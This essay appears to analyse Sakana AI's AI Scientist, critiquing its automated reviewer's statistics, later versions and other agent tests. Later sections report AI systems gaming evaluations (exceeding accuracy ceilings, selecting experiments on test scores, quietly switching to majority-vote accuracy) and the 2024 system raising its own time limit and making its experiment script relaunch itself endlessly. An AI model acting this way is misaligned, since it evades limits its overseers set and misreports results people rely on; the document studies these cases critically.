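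The best support for "near-human" is GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 0.65 ± 0.04, compared with 0.66 for people. But GPT-4o accepts nearly twice as large a share of the rejected papers as human committees do, and it turns away fewer of the accepted ones. Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, which may not suit someone trying to keep bad papers out.

The reviewer's behaviour also depends heavily on which model runs it. Claude accepted almost everything, despite the instruction to reject when unsure, and the developers had to raise its acceptance threshold to 8. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, rejected 94 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Llama struggled to follow the form.

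### How much "near-human" claims

Lu and colleagues report that the automated reviewer had an accuracy of 70 per cent, against 73 per cent for people, and an F1 score of 0.57, against 0.49. The reviewer's two figures come from different settings. When GPT-4o made the accept-or-reject decisions itself, its accuracy was 70 per cent, but it rejected three-quarters of the papers ICLR had accepted, and its F1 score was only 0.37. With the threshold of 6, F1 rises to 0.57 but accuracy falls to 66 per cent.

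Accuracy is easy to earn when most of the papers are rejections. The developers list 59 per cent for a rule that rejects everything, but their other results imply a higher figure. Claude accepted all of ICLR's accepted papers and 95 per cent of the rejected ones, and it agreed with ICLR on 40 per cent overall. If a is the share of papers that ICLR accepted, then

a + 0.05 · (1 − a) = 0.40,

which gives a ≈ 0.37. The results for the other models fit the same share. Rejecting every paper would therefore have scored about 63 per cent, only three points below GPT-4o with the threshold of 6.

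The developers call GPT-4o's F1 score "superhuman", but Claude also beat the human score, by 0.55 to 0.49, while rejecting almost nothing. Accepting every paper would have given an F1 score of 0.54, with a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 1. F1 also tends to rise with the share of good papers in the pool. The human figures imply that the NeurIPS committees accepted roughly 27 per cent of papers. In a pool with that share of accepted papers, GPT-4o's F1 score would be about 0.50 if its error rates stayed the same, almost equal to the human 0.49.

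Lu and colleagues also report a "human-level" AUC (area under the curve) of 0.65. AUC usually measures how often an accepted paper gets a higher score than a rejected one. But in their results it equals balanced accuracy for every language model, as it must if they calculated it from yes-or-no decisions, so it adds no further evidence.

The two conferences received different papers, and Yamada and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version that the comparison is not exact. They say that ICLR is the only main machine-learning conference to release all its decisions, and that the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one of its kind. These are fair reasons to make the comparison, but it can show only a rough similarity.

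The ICLR test was also easier than real reviewing in one respect. The developers had the original submissions for rejected papers, but only the final versions of accepted papers, which the authors could improve after review. ICLR's final versions normally carry a header stating that the conference published them, so unless someone removed it, the text showed that the paper had been accepted. GPT-4o still rejected 39 per cent of the accepted papers, so it can't have relied on the header very much.

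The human standard is low. At NeurIPS, one of two committees rejected 52 per cent of the papers that the other had accepted, so the developers can reasonably say that no program should have to predict decisions better than people do. But agreement with conference decisions is weak evidence that a reviewer can tell whether a generated paper's results are real. That question is more basic than a paper's importance, over which two committees can disagree without either being wrong.

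### The correlation with human scores

The developers, Lu and colleagues, also found that GPT-4o's overall score for a paper had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two randomly chosen human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14. They concluded that the program agrees with the average reviewer more closely than individual reviewers agree with each other.

Both correlations are very low. GPT-4o's score accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the human average (0.18 squared). With 500 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so the gap between them could be due to chance.

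The comparison favours the program as well, because an average is less noisy than one person's score and therefore easier to predict. If two reviewers' scores have correlation r, one reviewer's score should have a correlation with the average of k others of

r / √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

With r = 0.14 and three other reviewers, this gives a correlation of 0.21, so a human reviewer would probably predict the average of three colleagues at least as well as GPT-4o did.

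### What an acceptance means when good papers are rare

Suppose that the system writes 2,000 papers and that 5 per cent of them, or 100, deserve acceptance (an invented share). If p is that share, the proportion of accepted papers that deserve it is

p(1 − FNR) / (p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR),

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The rates from the developers' table would give these results:

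| Reviewer | Deserving papers accepted | Undeserving papers accepted | Share of acceptances that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accepting scores of 6 or more | 61 | 589 | 9% |
| Human committee | 48 | 323 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, own decision | 24 | 76 | 24% |

With the threshold of 6, more than nine in ten acceptances would be mistakes, and human committees would do only slightly better. GPT-4o's own decisions would produce the best shortlist because they let through so few bad papers, although their balanced accuracy is lower. Of the papers GPT-4o accepted, 24 per cent would deserve acceptance, but this figure is uncertain because a false positive rate of 0.04 is hard to measure precisely. The developers give that rate a margin of error of 0.02, so the share could be anywhere between 17 and 39 per cent.

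These rates come from human-written papers and may not apply to generated ones. In the example, GPT-4o scores about a third of the pool 6 or higher. It gave far lower scores to the papers that the AI Scientist wrote in 2024.

### Did any paper exceed the threshold?

The reviewer gave these mean scores in the developers' trial, with the highest score in brackets:

| Template | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek Coder | Llama 3.1 405B |
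|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 3.82 (6) | 3.70 (5) | 3.32 (5) | 2.30 (3) |
| NanoGPT | 4.05 (5) | 3.25 (5) | 3.21 (4) | 2.31 (3) |
| Grokking | 3.44 (5) | 2.92 (3) | 3.13 (4) | 2.00 (3) |

The average score across all 290 papers is 3.1. Only one of the twelve runs, Claude's on diffusion, produced a paper with a 6. That score meets but does not exceed the developers' threshold, so the abstract's wording is slightly too strong even if the reviewer's scores are taken at face value.

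Lu and colleagues say that "a few" of Claude's papers passed but don't give a number. Given the run's mean score, at most 21 of its 38 papers could have scored 6, even if all the others had received the lowest possible score of 1. That would be 7 per cent of all 290 papers, and the real share is probably much smaller.

Human submissions did far better under the same reviewer. From its error rates on the ICLR papers, the share with a score of at least 6 was

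0.61 × 0.37 + 0.31 × 0.63 ≈ 0.42.

42 per cent of ordinary submissions met the threshold, including 31 per cent of those that ICLR rejected. If the scores are meaningful, the typical generated paper ranks well below the typical conference submission. The ten papers the developers showcased scored between 3 and 5, so the automated reviewer would have rejected them all.

The scores seem to carry some information. They rank Claude's papers first and Llama's last on every template, which matches the developers' judgement from reading the papers. GPT-4o did not simply favour its own papers, since it rated Claude's higher.

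The scores are much less useful for judging whether a result is sound. "StyleFusion" got a 5, although its style labels appeared to be random. The grokking paper on reversed and negated numbers also got a 5, even though it had no related-work section. Claude's papers got their highest mean score on the NanoGPT template, where a few ideas gained an unfair advantage by leaking future tokens. That fault is hard to spot without the code.

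### What the reviewer missed in the dual-scale paper

GPT-4o rejected the dual-scale paper with an overall score of 5. It gave the paper 3 out of 4 for soundness and rated its own confidence at 4 out of 5. Besides the narrow choice of data, it criticised the heavy computation required and the lack of a theoretical justification. These concerns are valid, although the paper had already acknowledged the heavy computation.

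The automated reviewer missed the paper's false claim that a worse result on the crescent moons dataset was an improvement, an error it could have caught without knowing the code. The review's summary says that the experiments demonstrated "improvements in sample quality" and does not mention that dataset. The reviewer also did not ask for a comparison with a single network of the same size.

The faulty upscaling layer was harder to find from the text. Lu and colleagues credit the reviewer with asking how upscaling affects the local branch, but the review they print contains no such question. It contains a complaint that the "autoencoder aggregator" is unclear and a question about other types of aggregator. The code they print has no autoencoder. The model may have invented it or copied it from the example review in its prompt.

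The review is also inconsistent about the data, listing a comprehensive evaluation on several two-dimensional datasets as a strength and the limited variety of datasets as a weakness. Both comments could appear in a review of almost any small study.

### The Siegen test of the reviewer

Beel and colleagues tested the reviewer on seven papers generated in their trial and ten human-written papers from OpenReview, the site where ICLR publishes its reviews. The reviewer rejected all seven generated papers. The testers agreed with its complaint that the research used one small dataset, and with some of its concerns about theory and bias. But it overlooked missing sections, repeated text and flawed results, and it found none of the faults they considered truly serious.

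The seven rejections are weak evidence of good judgement. In its own decisions, GPT-4o accepted only about 11 per cent of the papers in the ICLR test, so a run of rejections was likely in any case.

Of the ten human papers, five had been successful and five had not. The reviewer rejected nine. Beel and colleagues say that these nine included four of the five successful papers, and that people had rejected the one paper it accepted. The two statements conflict, because if the reviewer accepted only an unsuccessful paper, it must have rejected all five successful ones. It agreed with the human decision on four of the ten papers if the first statement is wrong, or on six if the second is wrong.

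The Siegen testers saw a strong conservative bias and a poor match with human judgement. The bias fits the developers' own measurements only if the testers used the model's accept-or-reject recommendation, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.60. At that setting's error rates, the reviewer would accept 1.4 of the ten papers on average, with a 58 per cent chance of accepting no more than one. With the threshold of 6, it would accept 4.6 on average, and the chance of accepting no more than one would be under 2 per cent. Ten papers are too few to say much more about how well the reviewer separates good work from bad.

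Beel and colleagues also question whether the automated reviewer should aim to agree with human reviewers, who are subjective and often disagree with each other. The program could reach a different decision because it detected a real weakness or because it applied its criteria too rigidly. The testers suggest comparing its reviews with expert assessments of each paper. For the dual-scale paper, this would mean checking whether the program found the known errors, with much less weight given to its overall score.

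They considered the reviews shallow but more substantial than the brief, low-effort ones conferences sometimes receive. They recommended the reviewer for feedback, but not as a replacement for peer review. They also thought editors might not recognise its reviews as machine-written. Lu and colleagues had warned that widespread use of the tool could lower the quality of reviewing, and wanted people to label any review that AI had largely written.

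### The 2026 revalidation

The decisions in the first test had been public for about two years when the developers announced the system, so GPT-4o may have learned some of them in training. Lu and colleagues gave language models the opening lines of old reviews to complete, and the models' completions were far from the exact wording, which makes word-for-word memorization unlikely. But a model could still have learned that a paper had appeared at ICLR, or that later researchers had often cited it, without memorizing any review.

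For the *Nature* version, Yamada and colleagues addressed this by testing the reviewer on papers from 2025, after its model's training data ended, as well as on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. They switched to OpenAI's o4-mini but kept the design of five reviews and an area chair.

| ICLR papers | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting every paper | F1 | False positives | False negatives |
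|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The 2025 result is the best evidence in the reviewer's favour. The model could not have seen those decisions, but its balanced accuracy was still 0.66 ± 0.03, so it does not predict conference decisions from memory alone.

Yamada and colleagues take the fall from 69 to 66 per cent as a sign that contamination may exist but had "at most, a minimal effect". The effect could be larger. Combining the two results' margins of error gives a difference of three points, plus or minus five, so the true gap could be zero or as much as eight points. Eight points would be about two-fifths of the reviewer's advantage over guessing on the older papers. The two sets also differ in ways other than the model's exposure to them. ICLR had accepted about 35 per cent of the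 older sample and 44 per cent of the newer one, and the newer papers may have been harder or easier to judge.

Sakana AI announced that the reviewer "matches human performance" and cited the 69 per cent figure. The 2025 figure of 66 per cent is safer to quote and equals the human figure from NeurIPS. Sakana AI also noted that the reviewer's F1 score was higher than the human one. But accepting every paper would have given an F1 score of about 0.52 on the older set and 0.61 on the newer one, both above the human 0.49.

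The new reviewer is more lenient than the old one. It accepted 52 per cent of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected, three times the rate of the NeurIPS committees. In the earlier example, where 5 per cent of papers deserve acceptance, only about 8 per cent of the papers it accepted would deserve it, slightly fewer than with GPT-4o. It rejected only 17 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted, so it would keep most strong papers, but its acceptance would be weak evidence that a paper is strong.

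## Do better models cure the flaws?

The AI Scientist's developers expected better language models to fix most of its faults, and the Siegen testers also regarded the faults as technical hurdles. The rival view is that some of the faults come from how the developers built the system, so a better model would not fix them.

### Which faults belong to the model

Three of the 2024 faults look like limits of the models: LaTeX that would not compile, failed edits, and figures the system could not see. The other three come from the design: the system judged the novelty of its own ideas, its code went unchecked, and its reviewer was in-house. The table tracks all six faults in the template-free mode that Yamada and colleagues describe in *Nature* and in the Agentic Scientist, which Lange and colleagues released in October 2026.

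| Fault in 2024 | Template-free mode | Agentic Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX that would not compile | A reasoning model writes the file directly and revises it after automatic checks | The writing agent revises the file until it passes the checks or runs out of rounds |
| Failed edits | The system tries several versions of the script in parallel and debugs some of those that crash | Newer coding agents edit, run and correct the code |
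| Figures that no model looked at | GPT-4o inspects the plots and captions | An optional reviewing agent assesses the figures |
| Novelty judged by the system itself | Still the system's own judgement, after a literature search | No dedicated literature search until the write-up |
| No independent check of the code | OpenAI's o3 criticises code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote | Agents check the code against criteria set before the experiment |
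| Papers scored by the developers' reviewer | Same design, now with o4-mini | The same o4-mini reviewer |

The original system could not view its own figures, partly because of its design. GPT-4o, one of the four models in the 2024 trial, now inspects the plots. The main change was an added step that sends it the images.

Failed edits are a better example of a fault that goes away as models improve, though the evidence comes from other teams' systems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents that a team built in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three of the team's four research ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI as the primary author. By the summer of 2026, agents in another test were completing all the engineering on two demanding projects.

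The developers also fixed the lack of repeated runs, a design fault that made many of the 2024 results hard to trust. The template-free mode repeats experiments from different random starts and calculates the mean and standard deviation. It also has a separate stage for ablation studies.

Novelty has had less attention. Lange and colleagues say their agents often search the web while developing ideas, but the system doesn't require a literature search at that stage. In one project, the agents improved a program for training a language model on mathematics, mostly by combining published techniques. Lange and colleagues point out that the agents did not rediscover these techniques independently, since they could look them up and the underlying model had probably seen them in training. They acknowledge that none of their metrics measures novelty, and they propose a map linking each idea to earlier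 work. A better model might recognise more old ideas, but the system still has no separate test to check whether it did.

### What the rise with model release date shows

The developers' most direct evidence for their forecast is a chart in the *Nature* paper. Yamada and colleagues ran the system with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 and plotted the automated reviewer's scores against each model's release date. Papers by newer models scored higher. The fitted line accounts for about 52 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). The developers write that the improvement "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable.

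The chart is less informative about the template-based mode, which descends from the 2024 system. Each point for that mode is an average of only three results, compared with six for the template-free mode, and the developers give a single fit for both modes. If the newer models mostly ran without templates, part of the rise would come from the new design. Sakana AI says that both better models and changes to the system shaped the work over those eighteen months.

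The statistical significance is also weaker than it looks. Yamada and colleagues report a p-value below 0.00001, but the chart labels only thirteen models. For thirteen averages with R² = 0.517, the test statistic would be

t = √(0.517 × 11 / 0.483) ≈ 3.4,

which gives a p-value of about 0.006. The developers probably fitted the line to individual papers. Papers by one model share that model's strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence about release dates. Even so, 0.006 would make chance an unlikely explanation for the whole trend.

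The larger difficulty is what the scores measure, since the reviewer, o4-mini, sees only the paper. Suppose that its score depends on how sound the research is, V, and how convincing the paper reads, P:

score = aV + bP.

Because the same reviewer scored every paper, a bias that affects them all equally cannot create a trend. But newer models also write better, so P would rise with release date even if V stayed the same, and the chart cannot separate the two. o4-mini may also favour newer models' prose style.

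Good prose could fool human reviewers too, but several people would bring different knowledge and preferences, so a trend in their scores would not depend on the blind spots of one program built by the developers. People have not scored comparable papers by the older models, so there is no such trend to examine. The main evidence from human reviewers comes from a 2025 ICLR workshop. The team submitted three template-free manuscripts, selected by hand from a larger number, and one received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance.

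UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) announced that the system could carry out research from start to finish, "all without the assistance of humans". That describes how the system wrote each paper, but it omits that the team then selected among the papers, checking, among other things, whether the code correctly implemented the idea. People therefore did the independent check that the system lacked. Yamada and colleagues reply that without the filtering the same papers would still have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is true, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones.

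The scores also remained low. Yamada and colleagues say that the automated reviewer rated papers by recent models as approaching the borderline for a workshop. When they let the template-free mode run more experiments per paper, up to thirty, the average score rose by less than a point and stayed around 4 or below.

### Faults that a reader cannot find in the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that a good score could hide. They tested AI Scientist-v2 and another team's system, Agent Laboratory, but not the 2024 AI Scientist. They invented a task, learning a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, so that it could not have appeared in the models' training data.

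In one test, they flipped a share η of the labels in the test data without telling the systems. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so its expected accuracy would be

1 − η.

With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, a result well above 80 per cent is therefore a warning sign. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the ceiling in five of twenty runs, reporting between 97 and 100 per cent in four of them. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had trained on the test data. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

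A second test examined how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. Researchers normally choose using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end, because choosing by test results tends to favour lucky ones. If five equally good methods have independent measurement errors with standard deviation σ, the top scorer will look about 1.16σ better than it is, on average. For a true accuracy of 70 per cent and 1,000 test examples (invented values), that is about 1.7 percentage points.

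Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five experiments ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores but left the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound selector would have made the same choices as before. AI Scientist-v2 chose the top-ranked experiment in 82 per cent of trials before the reversal and in 31.5 per cent after it. It chose the bottom-ranked experiment, which now had the best test score, in 49 per cent of trials, up from zero.

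AI Scientist-v2 also chose easier datasets when it had access to earlier methods' results on them. The easiest fifth of the datasets made up 47 per cent of its choices with that information and 18 per cent without it. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of performance measures, but in 30 to 60 per cent of runs in each setting, the system replaced both of the measures they had specified.

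They then tested whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such faults. Given only the paper, it was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the code and logs as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. Some of the faults were artificial, because the systems had not produced enough examples of their own. The result is still a serious problem for the chart in *Nature*, because o4-mini also had only the papers. A rise in its scores is therefore weak evidence about faults of this kind.

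Luo and colleagues tested only two systems and ran AI Scientist-v2's coding steps with o3-mini, which newer models have long surpassed. A better model might ignore the test scores. But the designers could also hide those scores until the selection is over, which would work with any model.

### What the Agentic Scientist changed

Lange and colleagues did roughly that. Each task in the Agentic Scientist has one program that scores ideas during the search, and can have a second that evaluates the winner afterwards. When the system drafts a task itself, an agent checks that the two programs use different data. In the mathematics project, the best run reached 71.9 per cent on the data used in the search. On separate test data, the best program scored 68.0 per cent, up from 47.8 per cent for the starting program.

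The system also separates the idea from the experiment:

1. An ideation agent, which is not allowed to run experiments, writes a hypothesis that could prove false, a plan and a list of criteria for the code.
2. An execution agent writes and runs the code, and records whether it meets the criteria.
3. Other agents compare the best program with baselines and remove its new parts one at a time.
4. A writing agent drafts the paper and links each claim to its source in the results.
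5. An audit agent, working on a copy that it cannot alter, looks for claims that go beyond the results.

This provides much of the independent check that was missing in 2024. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge some circularity, because the same models can do the research and judge it against the criteria. The criteria also cover only what somebody thought to include.

The mathematics project showed how this can fail. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the system changed how it measured accuracy. The original procedure scored one answer per problem, while the altered one could take a majority vote over several. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, and all its wrong answers agreed, a majority of five would be right with probability

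10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The reported accuracy would rise by eight points even though the training had not improved. No instruction or criterion explicitly required a fixed procedure, and no automatic check flagged the change. The researchers found it when they inspected the programs by hand.

Lange and colleagues also repeated the comparison of models using the same system and tasks for each. They ran 14 combinations of model and coding tool on each of five tasks, for a total of 70 projects. Newer models again tended to get higher scores from the automated reviewer, and the trend was clearer among Claude models than among OpenAI's. The choice of coding tool made little difference. This is better evidence for the developers' forecast than the chart in *Nature*, because a redesign between versions cannot explain the rise.

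A program also measured how well each project's final method performed, which provided a partial check on the reviewer. Within each task, the rank correlation between measured performance and the reviewer's scores was 0.44, so performance accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in the reviewer's rankings. The scores therefore partly reflected how well the methods worked, but a method can perform well for reasons its paper gets wrong, as may have happened with the dual-scale paper in 2024.

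People still have a large role. Lange and colleagues describe that role most fully for a paper on error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the usual backward pass of error signals. Researchers chose the topic, the starting method and the first criteria, and later moved the best version to a new kind of task. They checked the code, figures and references before submitting the paper to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. One reviewer recommended a strong accept, one a weak accept and one a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk.

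The researchers corrected some familiar faults in the draft. One was a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, when the two performed about equally. Several citations did not support the sentences they were attached to, and the original work on error diffusion was missing. Before submission, the researchers added text equal to 17.5 per cent of the draft's length and deleted 10.7 per cent. The acceptance is good evidence that the system can help researchers, but it doesn't show how reviewers would have judged the unedited draft.

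By 2026, the developers had moved partway towards the rival view. Lange and colleagues write that reliable autonomy depends on the system that coordinates the agents as well as on the models, and that people should still inspect results that pass the system's checks.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what a strong model could do without the AI Scientist or any other system designed specifically for writing papers. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in the general-purpose agent program OpenClaw, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have shifted away from what a model expects. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model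 credit, processors for experiments and access to the web.

The original authors then graded the two papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did very good engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People had to fix only one software bug. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, as the AI Scientist often had in 2024. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the experiments went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result. This is a marked improvement on the AI Scientist's invented tables.

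The agents' weakness was research judgement. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors', and abandoned them after small tests that could not show whether they were right. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

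The design could be to blame for some of this, but the researchers had built in several safeguards. They set a minimum period for exploration, although a second agent could end it early. They also supplied three outside AI reviewing tools and a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents needed to rethink the research, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

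Opus 4.8 had an independent reviewer but could not make good use of it, which complicates the division between faults of the model and faults of the design. An independent reviewer is a sensible remedy for a system that judges its own work, but it helps only if the model can tell a fatal criticism from a minor one and starts again when the criticism is fatal.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred those. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of Claude or OpenClaw probably does not explain them. They plan a larger test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which Lange and colleagues were already using in the Agentic Scientist by October.

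## What the system did to its time limit

Most of the AI Scientist's faults spoiled its papers, but some of its code also caused trouble on the computers that ran it. In a passage of the 2024 paper on safe code execution, Lu and colleagues describe four kinds of trouble:

| What the system did | How often, in the developers' words | Consequence they report |
|---|---|---|
| Added code that made the experiment script start itself again | "in one run" | Python processes kept accumulating until somebody intervened |
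| Saved a checkpoint at every training step | "in another run" | The files took up nearly a terabyte |
| Tried to extend the time limit when experiments ran over it | "in some cases" | None |
| Imported unfamiliar Python libraries | "occasionally" | None, though they call it a further safety concern |

The attempts to extend the time limit became by far the best known, although the developers report no damage from them.

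A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network partway through training. Researchers usually save one every so often so that they can resume after a crash. Saving one at every step fills a disk quickly, even with a small network. Suppose that a network has ten million parameters (an invented size) and that each checkpoint stores three four-byte numbers per parameter, one for its value and two for the training method. Each checkpoint then takes up

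3 × 4 × 10,000,000 bytes = 120 megabytes,

and about 8,300 steps fill a terabyte.

Zvi wrote that the system was "downloading bizarre Python libraries", but Lu and colleagues say only that it imported them. An import statement loads a library that is already on the computer and fails if the library is missing. The system may also have downloaded libraries. A Japanese guide to running the released code, *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*, warns that the AI keeps installing new ones during experiments. These libraries are other people's code, running with the same permissions as the experiment.

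The developers also credit the lack of guardrails with some good results. They had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and in every run that produced a paper, the system caught the mistake and fixed it. It was therefore already changing parts of the template unrelated to its research idea.

### The two published screenshots

Sakana AI included two screenshots of the system's edits in its announcement, under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". Dharna and colleagues reproduced them with captions in 2026. One shows the system raising a time limit to four hours after an experiment had reached the original two-hour limit. The other shows it adding a call to `os.system`, a Python function that runs a command as if a user had typed it. The command starts the experiment script again.

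A reader transcribed some of the model's comments from the screenshots. In the time-limit case, the model noted that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds. It proposed changing `experiment.py` either to increase the limit or to add some way of handling timeouts. The edit worked roughly like this:

```python
# Simplified illustration, not the system's actual code

# Before the edit
if time.time() - start_time > 7200:     # two hours
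    stop_experiment()

# After the edit
if time.time() - start_time > 14400:    # four hours
    stop_experiment()
```

The function `time.time()` gives the current time in seconds, so the condition compares the time elapsed with the limit. Doubling the limit does not speed up the experiment. The model could have trained for fewer steps or used a smaller network, although either change might have made the result harder to compare with the baseline. It could also have looked for slow code to improve without changing the experiment.

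In the other screenshot, the model explained that its new line would start the next experiment automatically once the current one had finished. The result was a loop:

```python
# Simplified illustration, not the system's actual code

train_network()
save_results()
os.system("python experiment.py --out_dir=run_2")   # the added line
```

The new copy of the script contains the same last line, so it starts another copy when it finishes, and so on without end. `os.system` also waits for the command it has started, which keeps every earlier copy open. If each experiment takes T minutes, the number of copies open after t minutes is

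⌊t / T⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten-minute experiments (an invented length), 73 copies would be open after twelve hours. If the system put the call near the top of the script, the copies would accumulate much faster.

A time limit in the harness might not stop the script from relaunching itself, because if the harness stops only the script it started, the later copies can keep running. That may be why somebody had to step in. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that the script called itself endlessly and crashed, and they did not mention anyone intervening. Both versions could be true, since a crash can still leave processes that someone has to clear up.

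### Which file the system edited

Sakana AI wrote in the announcement that the system had tried to improve its chances by "modifying and launching its own execution script". In both cases, the evidence suggests that this script was `experiment.py`, which the system executes, though readers could easily take the phrase to mean the harness.

The developers identify the file the system edited to relaunch itself. Lu and colleagues write that it put the code "in the experiment file", and Dharna and colleagues also place the call in the experiment script. For the time limit, the 2024 paper says only that the system tried to edit "the code".

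The technology site Ars Technica covered the announcement in *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime* (Edwards, 2024). That headline is a revision, made "for clarity and accuracy"; Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* preserves the original. The revision changed "its own code" to "experiment code" and "modified" to "attempts to modify". Edwards still described the edited file as "the experiment file that controls how the system operates", which mixes up the experiment with the harness.

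The commenter nostalgebraist examined the time-limit screenshot most closely, in a reply to Zvi's piece on the forum LessWrong. He compared the screenshot with the released code and found that the edited line subtracts times using a variable named `og_t0`, which the released templates use in `experiment.py` to measure how long an experiment takes. The released harness enforces its time limit differently, in a separate file called `perform_experiments.py`. He concluded that the system had edited `experiment.py`, which the developers had asked it to edit. The model's comment in the screenshot names the same file.

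This is strong evidence about which file the system edited, but it does not show where the time limit came from. None of the released templates uses `og_t0` to stop an experiment, and nostalgebraist could not match either screenshot to the released experiment logs. He supposed that an earlier version of the template had contained a time limit, which the developers later moved to the harness.

The model might instead have written the limit itself during an earlier attempt. The template already recorded the starting time, so a check would have taken only a line or two of code, and the model's comment mentions adding a way to handle timeouts. Dharna and colleagues write in their caption that the system "doubled down" on changing the limit, which could mean that it had tried before or, loosely, that it doubled the number.

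The origin of the limit affects whether the edit could have worked. An experiment stops at whichever limit it reaches first:

time allowed = min(limit in `experiment.py`, limit in the harness).

In the released version, the harness has its own two-hour limit. If it had that limit at the time, raising the one in `experiment.py` to four hours would not have given the experiment more time. Otherwise, the experiment could have run for up to four hours.

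The timeout message in the screenshot doesn't settle this. It looks like the message a harness prints after stopping a run, which would suggest that a limit outside the script already existed. But the script could also have printed the message itself before exiting, and the harness could then have passed it on as an ordinary error.

After comparing the files, nostalgebraist opened an issue on the project's GitHub page asking the developers to clarify. The developers' account two years later, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna et al.), does not explain the mismatch. It again describes the edits as changes to the system's "own execution scripts" and does not mention that the released version keeps its time limit elsewhere.

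### Conflicting accounts of the sandbox

Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code" and blamed this for several of the unexpected results. In the announcement, Sakana AI also proposed sandboxing to fix the problems in the screenshots. Neither account suggests that the system escaped from anything.

The August 2026 version differs considerably. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that they had let the system run code "within a controlled sandbox" and had given it a two-hour budget. The collection titles the case "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints" and adds that the system sometimes targeted the sandbox itself. Cong Lu and Clune worked on both versions, so the difference can't come from an outsider misunderstanding the project.

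The two accounts could both be true. The 2024 statement is about sandboxing "in the code", and the developers could have run that code inside a container or on a separate machine. "Sandbox" may also be a loose name for the experiment folder and its time limit. But any sandbox still allowed the system to fill nearly a terabyte of storage and to keep starting processes until a person intervened.

The 2024 description is probably more reliable, because the developers wrote it much closer to the events and it fits the damage they reported. Neither account shows code escaping a container, reaching another machine or changing the harness.

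The later account is also less careful than the same collection's account of another case. Dharna and colleagues retell how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. They explain that press reports left out how much the researchers had helped, including by suggesting that the model hire someone. A similar correction for the AI Scientist would have included the system's permission to edit the experiment script and the very limited sandboxing reported in the 2024 paper.

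The released prompt doesn't include the time limit, so the model gets that information only after a run has failed. The phrase "two-hour budget" could therefore also mislead, because it suggests that the developers had told the model in advance how long it could take.

### What the developers have not reported

Nobody outside the project can tell how often the system tried to extend its limit. Lu and colleagues write "in some cases", while the announcement mentions a single case. Dividing the number of cases by the number of ideas in the reported trial could be misleading, because the screenshots match no released log and the edits may date from earlier development work. A more useful figure would be the share of timed-out experiments in which the system raised the limit instead of shortening the run, but for that the developers would also have to report how many experiments timed out.

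They do not name the language model responsible either, so all four models in the trial might have behaved this way, or only one. It is also unclear which template the system was using and whether it made the experiment faster after changing the limit.

The wording of the prompt at the time is also unknown. In the released code, nostalgebraist found no instruction to leave the time limit alone and no explanation of how the experiment script differs from the harness. He wasn't sure he had seen all the text that Aider adds to the developers' prompt. An earlier version might also have contained a warning, for instance in a comment beside the limit, that the developers removed when they moved the limit to the harness.

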